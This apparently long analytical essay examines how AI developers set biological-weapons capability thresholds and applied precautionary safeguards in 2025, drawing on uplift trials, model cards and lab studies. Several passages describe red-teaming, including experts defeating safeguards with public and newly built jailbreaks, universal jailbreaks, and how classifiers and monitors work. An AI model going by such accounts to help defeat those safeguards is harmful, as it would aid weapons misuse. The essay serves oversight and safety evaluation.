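The number was so hard to establish because it depends on an estimate of where danger begins, which is 600 in the example. If danger begins at 300 instead, tests that trigger at 100 give only a threefold buffer, which is smaller than the fourfold interval. The model that passed at 96 would already be past the point where danger begins when the developer tested it at 384.

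To choose the size of a safety buffer, a developer has to know how test scores rise with compute and which score corresponds to real harm. METR (2024) wrote that a good continuous measure of capability would let developers define such a buffer and forecast when they would need new protections. It also listed the obstacles: nobody knows exactly which abilities an attack would require or how the world would respond to one, and legal and ethical limits prevent testers from staging anything too realistic.

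Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts and a change in the burden of proof. Under the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. If a model was only just below the threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

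The new rule improved on a numerical buffer in one respect, because it made uncertainty a reason to add safeguards. A numerical buffer can fail without anyone noticing if the developer trusts a wrong estimate. But the new rule relied more on the company's own judgment, since the chief executive and the same officer decided whether the evidence was good enough.

### False alarms and misses

Google DeepMind planned to run the tests behind its alerts, called early warning evaluations, often enough to be warned before a model reached a critical capability level. Under its first framework, if a model set off an alert, the company would study the results and draw up a plan, which could include tighter security or protections against misuse. Google DeepMind's models began to set off these alerts in 2025.

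Headroom is defensible only if such tests detect when a model is approaching the threshold. Most are rule-out tests, in which the model attempts something easier than the dangerous task. A model that answers biology questions badly is unlikely to be a good adviser on biological weapons, but the developer learns much less from good answers, because making a weapon also takes laboratory skill, materials and persistence.

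Tests become less informative as models approach a threshold, which is when the information matters most. Improving models pass the easier tests, which can then no longer show that a model is below the threshold. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

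A developer that has to act on such uncertain evidence can make two kinds of mistake, and they are not equally bad. A false alarm costs money, while a miss may cost lives. Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million and a catastrophe would cost $200 billion, which is within the range Anthropic used to define one in 2023. The safeguards are worth buying if they reduce the probability of that catastrophe by more than

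$100 million ÷ $200 billion = 0.05%

or one in 2,000. On these invented figures, a developer should act on fairly slight evidence of danger.

Defenders of higher thresholds can argue that false alarms do harm beyond the expense of the safeguards. The skills that help someone make a weapon are also likely to help medical researchers, so unnecessary safeguards could hinder their work. METR warned against tests that constantly raise false alarms, and against a situation in which cautious developers slow down while careless ones race ahead. Anthropic later considered one threshold in its first policy too low. In 2024 it decided that the self-copying abilities in its original ASL-3 definition would not have required ASL-3 safeguards.

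These drawbacks are a good reason to keep the first response modest, so that a false alarm does little damage, but they do not make it wise to wait for strong evidence of a danger that could kill thousands of people.

### Several thresholds instead of one

A developer can add thresholds below the dangerous level. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025), Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes building frameworks around "precursory" capabilities, the smaller skills without which a model cannot do the dangerous thing. If a model lacks even one of them, the developer can rule out the danger. As the model acquires more of them, the developer can add protections in stages.

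Pistillo argues that these skills would be clearer to test than phrases like "meaningfully improved assistance", and that outsiders could check the results more easily. He wants standards bodies to agree on a list that every company would use. The Frontier Model Forum's biosafety brief has a similar list, but for judging whether a model has reached the main threshold. It includes helping someone acquire materials, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and assisting with a weapon's release.

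He also sets out the case against his proposal. Researchers may not understand AI capabilities well enough to break them into necessary steps, and experts may never agree on the list. An international standard usually takes about three years to develop, which is a serious problem because developers treated models as having reached several of the original thresholds in less time. Companies might agree more quickly on what "meaningful" means.

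Pistillo replies that companies could start with the skills experts already agree on. The Frontier Model Forum could produce an early version, and the formal standards bodies could refine it later. This answers the worry about delay better than the worry about knowledge, because experts could be wrong that a skill is necessary. A model could then reach the dangerous level without it, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

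Developers have adopted parts of the idea. From 2024, Anthropic used a checkpoint that came before its thresholds for automated AI research. A model reached the checkpoint when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic would then begin testing for the full threshold, and it aimed to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so by that point.

Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it already applied safeguards before models reached its critical levels. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter summary, these trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical.

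Lower thresholds help only if the developer has to do something when a model crosses them, which was not true of OpenAI's old Medium level. If the first threshold triggers modest but binding requirements, a developer has much less reason to leave a lot of headroom before its rules apply. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic accepts part of this argument for automated research, writing that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements.

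## What did developers do in 2025 when they could not rule out biological risk?

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model that it could not confidently place below its threshold for biological weapons. None concluded that its model had crossed the threshold, but all three applied extra safeguards, based on evidence ranging from a small experiment with human participants to the judgment of invited experts.

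### Claude Opus 4

In February 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold to release with the company's ordinary ASL-2 protections. But the model had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic then decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next top model, even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. The company wanted the protections ready before its rules required them, and it expected to need practice in running them.

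A model reached the ASL-3 threshold if it could give people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree significantly more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the tools of 2023 could. Anthropic ran its own tests only for biology and relied on British and American government bodies for the rest.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic wrote in the models' *System Card* (2025) that it had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the ASL-3 threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would show it had. It did rule out the next level, ASL-4, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes.

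Anthropic called the decision precautionary, but its policy gave it little choice, because the burden was on the company to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. The company did choose to prepare the safeguards in advance.

### The weapons-planning trial

For its most direct test, Anthropic hired participants through two contracting firms and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. Each group had eight to ten members. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on how well they covered the main steps.

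| Group | Average score | Uplift over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Uplift is the score with the model divided by the score without it, so for Opus 4 it is roughly 63 ÷ 25, or about 2.5×. Anthropic's published ratios differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift in the previous round was 1.53× after Deloitte's regrading.

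Anthropic had set 2.8× as the highest acceptable uplift and expected significant additional risk at 5× or more. Opus 4's result was below 2.8×, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close" to that limit that it could not rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold.

That caution is easy to defend because the trial was so small. With a control score of 25%, the lower line, an uplift of 2.8×, corresponds to a score of 70%. Given the stated margin, the Opus 4 group's score could be anywhere from 50% to 76%, which includes the line. The Sonnet 4 group's range ends at 53%, well below it. But the control group's score was uncertain too. If it was really 15%, which is within the stated margin, the Sonnet 4 group's 42% would also be a 2.8× uplift.

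The trial may overstate the danger. Every participant in every group made critical mistakes, and Anthropic warned that a written plan is a weak guide to what an attacker could do in practice. But Anthropic kept a similar threshold to be conservative.

The upper line is harder to make sense of. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that five times the control score would be 125%. Anthropic didn't say whether a plan could score more than 100%. If it could not, the highest possible uplift in this trial was 4×, and no model could have reached the upper line. Anthropic also gave an alternative, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means a gain of 80 percentage points, the model group would have needed to score 105%. Ho and Berg also couldn't tell where the two lines came from or how Deloitte's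 grading worked, because Anthropic had not published the marking scheme.

The trial had faults, but it was unusual. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a July comparison of seven developers, lists this trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. OpenAI and Meta had run trials with people on older models, but most of the evidence about new models came from tests without human participants.

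### The other tests, and why Sonnet 4 was exempt

Anthropic ran several such tests on both models, most of them rule-out tests.

| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task, first version | Below 50% rules the threshold out, above 80% points to a crossing | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task, second version | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 questions | 17 questions |
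| Virology questions with images | Matches the expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Close to human level on three |

The scores on the two long tasks come from five attempts each. Opus 4 exceeded the upper line on one of them, which is the strongest result in favour of ASL-3. The results on the weapons questions are evidence against it. Neither model came near the line, and both did slightly worse than earlier versions of Claude, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts on the virology questions with images, so Anthropic called that test saturated, meaning it could no longer show that a model was below the threshold.

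Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days trying to get dangerous help from the models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon but still made errors that would have caused many attackers to fail. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried before.

The specialists reported that Sonnet 4 performed about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly worse than Opus 4. This and the lower uplift in the planning trial persuaded Anthropic to release Sonnet 4 without ASL-3 safeguards. However, the model scored above 50% on both long virology tasks. Scores below 50% would have ruled the threshold out, but Anthropic's own scheme calls for additional evaluation in the range where Sonnet 4 scored. The participants in the planning trial also used an early version of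 Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic planned further tests but did not expect them to change its decision. The results are stronger evidence that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4 than they are of how far it was below the threshold.

One internal team tested several versions of each of the two models during training. It collected the scores that any version achieved, because different versions did well in different areas. The team then wrote a report on the tests, and a second internal team criticised it before the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decided on the two models.

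Ho and Berg, who examined the biological testing of eight developers, thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. They did not think the tests gave strong evidence that an amateur could build a weapon with a model's help, but they thought the tests could not rule it out either. Most of the public question sets had become too easy for the models, and none of the developers' tests measured practical laboratory skill or access to a suitable laboratory. Ho and Berg also noted that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result brings extra work. Anthropic had published more than its rivals, with ten biological tests for Opus 4 compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

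### What ASL-3 added

The new protections against misuse apply to long conversations more than to single questions. Biosecurity experts had told Anthropic that a model would mainly be useful to an attacker over many steps and repeated exchanges. The company therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably defeat a model's defences. It did not try to withhold commonly available facts, since they add little to the danger.

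Anthropic's main defence is a set of classifiers that block a narrow range of harmful material as it appears. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Slower programs check conversations afterwards for anything the classifiers missed. Anthropic also pays researchers who report universal jailbreaks and watches online forums and black markets for new ones. It exempts vetted organisations from some of the blocking so that legitimate scientists can work.

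Anthropic implemented more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, under a standard it had revised on 14 May. Two people must now approve access to the weights. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that store them. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit gives the company time to notice a theft in progress.

Anthropic tried the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before the launch, and outside researchers found a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked. The company said it had found effective fixes. It also repeated the biology prompts that had drawn harmful answers from Opus 4, and the new safeguards blocked every one of those answers. Anthropic still expected that the first version of the safeguards "will almost certainly not be perfect", and reserved the right to remove them if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below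 the threshold.

### What OpenAI means by High

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Novices here are people with a basic technical background in the subject. OpenAI worries that such a model would make terrorist attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use laboratory equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

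OpenAI decides in advance which results on its automated tests would suggest that a model may have reached the High capability threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, weighs those results with all the other evidence, including how far it trusts the tests. The group can conclude that the model has reached the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to reach the threshold, before any formal finding. Its rule requires the High safeguards for models that reach the threshold, whereas Anthropic's rule also covers models whose status is unclear.

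### The June warning

OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025, that it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold. It conceded that its assessments depended on hard-to-test assumptions about weapons-making and could not definitively predict misuse, but it did not want to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It added that a High finding could mean delaying a release, limiting who could use the model or turning off features.

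Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives had told the news site Axios they expected the classification soon. The article called it the company's highest risk tier, but the Critical tier is higher.

By June, OpenAI had already put early versions of the safeguards on several existing models, including o3, which it still classed below High. It said this experience had helped it improve the automated systems and the process by which staff review suspicious conversations.

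### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, but acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The test results were mixed, and few showed much improvement over o3. OpenAI tested a version of the model that was not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

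| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology experiments that went wrong | Above the human average, but no better than earlier models | Average 40% |
| 108 questions on finding errors in laboratory protocols | Best of the models tested, but below the experts | Median expert 42%, experts' consensus answers 54% |
| Questions on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | Above most experts, but below their consensus answers | 80th-percentile expert 63%, consensus answers 80% |

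SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the agent was about as good as o3 at most tasks but better at those that involved finding and combining many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that kind, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio thought this ability would be particularly useful to someone with bad intentions. Some of SecureBio's other results may understate the agent's ability, because partway through testing it began answering after one short step of reasoning, and its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's.

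OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the model. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience, in some cases cutting days of research to minutes. They were less worried about beginners, who would still need practical skill and judgment. The model made mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a partly experienced person.

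These opinions don't match the High threshold well, because it concerns novices and the experts saw the greatest benefit for people who were already trained. OpenAI based its decision on the trend instead. It had considered its earlier models to be on the cusp of High, and reasoned that small improvements could eventually add up to a model that passed the threshold, even if none was alarming alone. That is a sensible way to handle gradual progress, because a developer that looks only at the latest improvement may never find one large enough to justify acting.

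### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed biology instructions that could serve either research or an attack. Two automated monitors also check every conversation. A fast program flags anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model decides whether the content is too dangerous to show the user. Staff and automated systems look for and ban people who try to misuse the agent, and in extreme cases OpenAI may contact the police.

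OpenAI published figures for how well each part worked:

- The model gave safe answers to 88% of the hardest prompts, which biologists with doctorates had written to defeat its training. OpenAI's o4-mini, which it did not class as High, managed 78%.
- The first monitor caught 96% of the content related to biology.
- On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second monitor caught 84% of the content it should have blocked. About a third of what it flagged did not need blocking.

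Each layer of OpenAI's safeguards lets some dangerous material through, and the company relies on the other layers to catch it. It tuned the monitors to catch as much as possible, and accepted that they would sometimes block harmless work. It was also building a programme to give vetted biodefence and life-science researchers a less restricted version of the model.

The safeguards also covered a risk outside the definition of High. Outside experts had told OpenAI that a model might also help people with existing expertise to make, modify and use known biological threats, and the company took measures against this before the launch. Such help is close to the old Medium level, which had required no extra safeguards.

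### GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High as well. OpenAI again had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, and described the model as still "on the cusp." The main reason it gave was "organizational readiness." Later updates might make the model more capable, and OpenAI wanted the safeguards working by then.

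SecureBio's tests suggest that GPT-5 was no more dangerous in biology than o3.

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |

Yet OpenAI had placed o3 below High in April. If these scores justified precaution in August, they also did in April, so the new label reflects OpenAI's growing caution more than any jump in ability. The practical difference between the two models was also smaller than the difference in their labels, because o3 already had early versions of the same safeguards.

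### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

In February 2025, Google DeepMind adopted *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, which kept the early-warning alerts that come before its critical capability levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered one of these alerts for cyberattack capability.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered the first biological alert. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, reports that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company needed further study to determine whether the model had also reached the critical level.

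A model was at that level if it could significantly help someone with few resources use scientific protocols with both peaceful and harmful uses, and so substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind measured this increase against what the person could do without any generative AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had instead compared their models with the tools available in a particular year.

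The alert was based mainly on expert judgment. Eight company experts and seven outside experts worked through specific attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but they agreed that the model helped substantially more than web searches at some stages.

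Other test results were consistent with this. Deep Think scored higher than any earlier Gemini model on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Its longer answers were often more detailed than those of earlier models and sometimes more accurate, but they did not consistently get a user past all the difficult steps. In interim results, outside testers reported that it still made errors only an expert would notice. A beginner might follow such advice without knowing it was wrong, which makes the model less useful to the kind of person the threshold describes.

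Google DeepMind added safeguards before release because it could not rule out that its model had reached the critical level. It made the model and the surrounding software block dangerous answers, and limited how many requests a user could make. Automated systems review usage afterwards and pass suspicious cases to human experts, who can have accounts disabled. Red teams try to break these defences. The company's security already met the standard its framework required for that level. Before the launch, its internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a written argument that the safeguards were adequate.

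### The November reversal

Within four months, Google DeepMind reported that later analysis had confirmed that Deep Think had not reached the critical level. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, also found that the company's new model, Gemini 3 Pro, had not even set off the biological alert. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional mode of that model.

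Gemini 3 Pro did not set off an alert that the older Deep Think had, which is odd, especially since the newer model's biological knowledge had not declined. It did better than Deep Think on questions about laboratory work, with a notable gain on one set, and showed no significant change on virology.

The most likely explanation is that the company had changed what it was measuring. In September 2025 Google DeepMind had "sharpened" its definitions to pick out the threats that needed the strictest treatment. Under the new definition, a model reaches the biological level if its help to people with low to medium resources leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on what the model can explain, how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. Google DeepMind considered the new framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Without results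 for both models under the same definition, the alerts can't show whether the risk went up or down.

Google DeepMind had other grounds for thinking the risk was limited. Its experts found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time by summarising public information, and that its answers were not detailed enough for someone with few resources to act on. Outside testers thought it could save time for technically trained users but was of little use to others and sometimes hindered them. The company also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work with either AI models, including the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro, or only the internet. In June, Ho and Berg had found that developers' tests did not measure practical skill. This kind of trial comes closer to measuring it than a written plan does.

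Google DeepMind kept its biological safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro even though the model had not reached the alert threshold. Its early 2026 successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, set off no new alerts, according to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

### The decisions compared

The three companies handled uncertain evidence differently. Anthropic asked whether it could show that the model was far enough below the threshold. Google DeepMind asked whether it could rule out that the model had reached the critical level, and allowed a margin for errors in its tests. OpenAI relied on the overall judgment of its advisory group, which gave more weight to future models than to GPT-5 itself when it classified GPT-5.

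None of the companies announced that it had delayed a release to get its safeguards ready. Anthropic and OpenAI had begun building theirs before the arrival of the models they designated, and Google DeepMind already had the required security.

| Model | Finding | Standard of proof | Safeguards added | Was the release delayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Undetermined | ASL-3 applies unless Anthropic can show the model is far enough below | Real-time classifiers, monitoring, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, over 100 security controls | No delay announced |
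| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Below the threshold | Same | None beyond ASL-2 | No delay announced |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High without definitive evidence | Overall judgment, based on a series of small improvements | Refusal training, two monitors on all conversations, account bans | No delay announced |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Treated as High while "on the cusp" | Overall judgment, mainly to prepare for later updates | OpenAI's safeguards for High in biology | No delay announced |
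| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Alert reached; critical level undetermined, then ruled out by November | Safeguards apply if the company cannot rule out the critical level | Blocking of dangerous answers, usage monitoring, account enforcement | No delay announced |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Neither the alert nor the critical level reached | Expected harm, under a revised definition | Existing biological safeguards kept | No delay announced |

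## Do the 2025 precautionary designations answer the charge?

The designations answer part of the charge. Anthropic and OpenAI each applied the safeguards for a biological threshold less than two years after first writing one, so those thresholds were within reach of the models they built later. The safeguards were also substantial, which counts against the claim that crossing a threshold changes little. But no company announced that it had held back a model, and we can infer little about other dangers from caution about biology.

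### What the developers can claim

All three companies added safeguards, although the evidence was mixed enough that any of them could have announced that its model was below the threshold, and few outsiders could have proved it wrong. In Anthropic's planning trial, the uplift from Opus 4 was below the company's line. The experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI worried less about beginners than about trained people. A company that had set its threshold high to avoid obligations would have used results like these to argue that its model didn't reach it.

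In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI for this on behalf of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Teran recommended that other developers copy the decision to classify the model as High "even without definitive evidence of risk". Teran also raised open questions about how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers who wanted fuller access, and how quickly it would catch an attacker.

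UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, partly answers the question about jailbreaks. The institute attacked the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert defeated the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to defeat the second. The institute attributes this kind of progress to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's safety training. It has still found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Because it does not name the two systems, readers cannot tie the improvement to a particular designation.

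Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build its safeguards, that it could do so at "reasonable costs" to its operations, and that some other companies then introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. This is the company's own account, but UK AISI has evidence that safeguards do not automatically get stronger as models improve. Across the systems in one public attack competition, it found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. Resistance depended instead on how much effort the developer had put into defence, and some recent systems could still be broken with basic, publicly available jailbreaks.

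A company needs a reason to put effort into safeguards, which could be a framework, fear of a scandal, or the convictions of its staff. Either the framework or the other motives could explain OpenAI's early safeguards on o3, since the company added them before any High finding but while preparing for one. Without the frameworks, the safeguards would probably have come later, though no one knows how much later.

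### What the critics can still say

The designations do not refute the claim that no framework has stopped a release, because the safeguards were ready at each launch.

A good framework should produce smooth launches. In METR (2026), a researcher who helped run the largest laboratory trial of AI assistance argues that developers should build and test safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. The recent classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that waits for proof will have to rush them or postpone its release. On this view, the absence of delays in 2025 is a sign of good preparation. It also means that the hardest promise in the frameworks, to delay a model until its safeguards are ready, went untested that year, because no company publicly faced having a finished model with unfinished safeguards.

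A company can also withdraw a provisional finding, as Google DeepMind did with Deep Think. Some freedom to do this is reasonable, because a company that could never lift a precaution would be slower to take one. Whether the company keeps the protections after withdrawing the finding matters more, and Google DeepMind kept its biological safeguards.

The objection about who decides is stronger. Outside experts tested the models and gave their opinions, but the companies set the thresholds, weighed the results and made the decisions. Anyone who thought OpenAI was wrong to class o3 below High, for example, had no way to appeal. To their credit, the companies used their discretion cautiously in the summer of 2025, but their rules would have allowed them to interpret much the same evidence less cautiously.

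The designations concern only one kind of danger, and this is the biggest limit on what they prove, because a developer can be careful about that danger and lax about others. UK AISI found that safeguards had improved most against biological misuse, and that it was often much easier to get the same model to help with other harmful requests. Biological misuse may be easier to guard against because the dangerous requests have fewer innocent uses.

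A model's abilities also differ between kinds of weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that Amazon ran on a frontier model before its release. Amazon asked 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only public tools, some also had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then used it to revise the plan. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had been produced using the model.

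Amazon's researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons and found the least uplift for biological ones. They conclude that developers must evaluate each domain separately. But in 2025, Anthropic's new classifiers covered only biology at launch, and OpenAI's framework had stopped tracking radiological and nuclear weapons. Amazon's result comes from one model and may not hold for others, but it shows why a cautious decision about biology doesn't establish that the rest of a framework is cautious enough.

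Amazon responded to the radiological finding by training the model on adversarial examples and updating its content filter. Gupta and colleagues then repeated the tests and found that the model no longer exceeded their thresholds. In this case, too, the developer fixed the model before wider release instead of withholding it.

### Did the designations overstate the danger?

A sceptic could instead argue that the thresholds were too low, or that the companies were too quick to act on them. Models that explain virology well may be little help to a beginner doing lab work, and a company that announces its product might help someone build a weapon is also advertising how capable the product is.

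The best test is to put beginners in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received no protocols and no training in technique beyond safety. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet with AI tools blocked or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

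The models ran without safety classifiers. They included Claude Opus 4, the first model under ASL-3, so the trial tested Anthropic's concern almost directly. GPT-5 was added on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus.

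In a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a human protein (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*).

| | Hong and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 10 novices |
| Time allowed | 8 weeks | About 3 days per attempt, two attempts |
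| Main models | Claude Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 | ChatGPT o1 |
| Success with a model | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 4 of 5 |
| Success with the internet only | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 3 of 5 |
| Published | February 2026 | December 2025 |
| Age of the models by then | About nine months for Opus 4 | About a year |

The Los Alamos study is too small to support a conclusion. Three of the five people with the model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it, but the gap narrowed after a second attempt. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck.

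The larger trial is evidence against the idea that models in 2025 could turn beginners into virologists. Participants with models did no better on the main measure, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less confident that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that they were missing out.

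The trial does not show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that it would probably have missed even a sizeable effect. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks after the fact, and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also got further through the procedures and did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

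Anthropic had set 2.8× as the highest uplift it would accept in its planning trial, and the top of the laboratory range is just below that. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is based on scores for written plans and the second on success in the laboratory. Still, it suggests that Opus 4 was below the level Anthropic feared, at least for an average beginner. A determined attacker might get more out of a model than paid volunteers with four hours of training in using AI, but would also have to find the materials and set up a laboratory, both of which the laboratory trial provided.

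The results differ for written work. UK AISI found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, cites a study in which models made novices 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based tasks. The review calls the laboratory evidence mixed, and the large trial is the main experiment it cites on that question. UK AISI also says that novices in its unpublished studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it gives no success rate for people without one.

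### Judging the decisions by what people knew

The developers had none of these laboratory results when they made their decisions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, show what well-informed people expected at about that time. Before the large trial's results came out, they surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, an uplift of more than twofold. The virologists, who predicted 30% and 40%, were the least accurate.

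The companies' caution was therefore in line with what specialists believed. It was arguably also good value. Parry and colleagues asked for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3% if a future trial found 5% of novices succeeding with models, and 0.7% if it found 25% with models against 5% without. For damage of $1 trillion, the expected cost of the difference is

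0.4% × $1 trillion = $4 billion

Suppose again that safeguards cost $100 million and would remove all of this extra risk. They would be worth buying if the chance of such a large uplift were more than one in 40 ($100 million ÷ $4 billion). In mid-2025 a reasonable person could have put the chance higher than that. The trial has since made it look lower for that summer's models, because a fivefold uplift is far above the top of the trial's range.

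Learning the result did not make most forecasters much less worried. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Concern continues partly because newer models may do better. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, a research institute. They looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right fragments and method before starting practical work. The original analysis had suggested that 56 of the 77 people with models chose correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 used a combination that could have worked, and 12 people succeeded.

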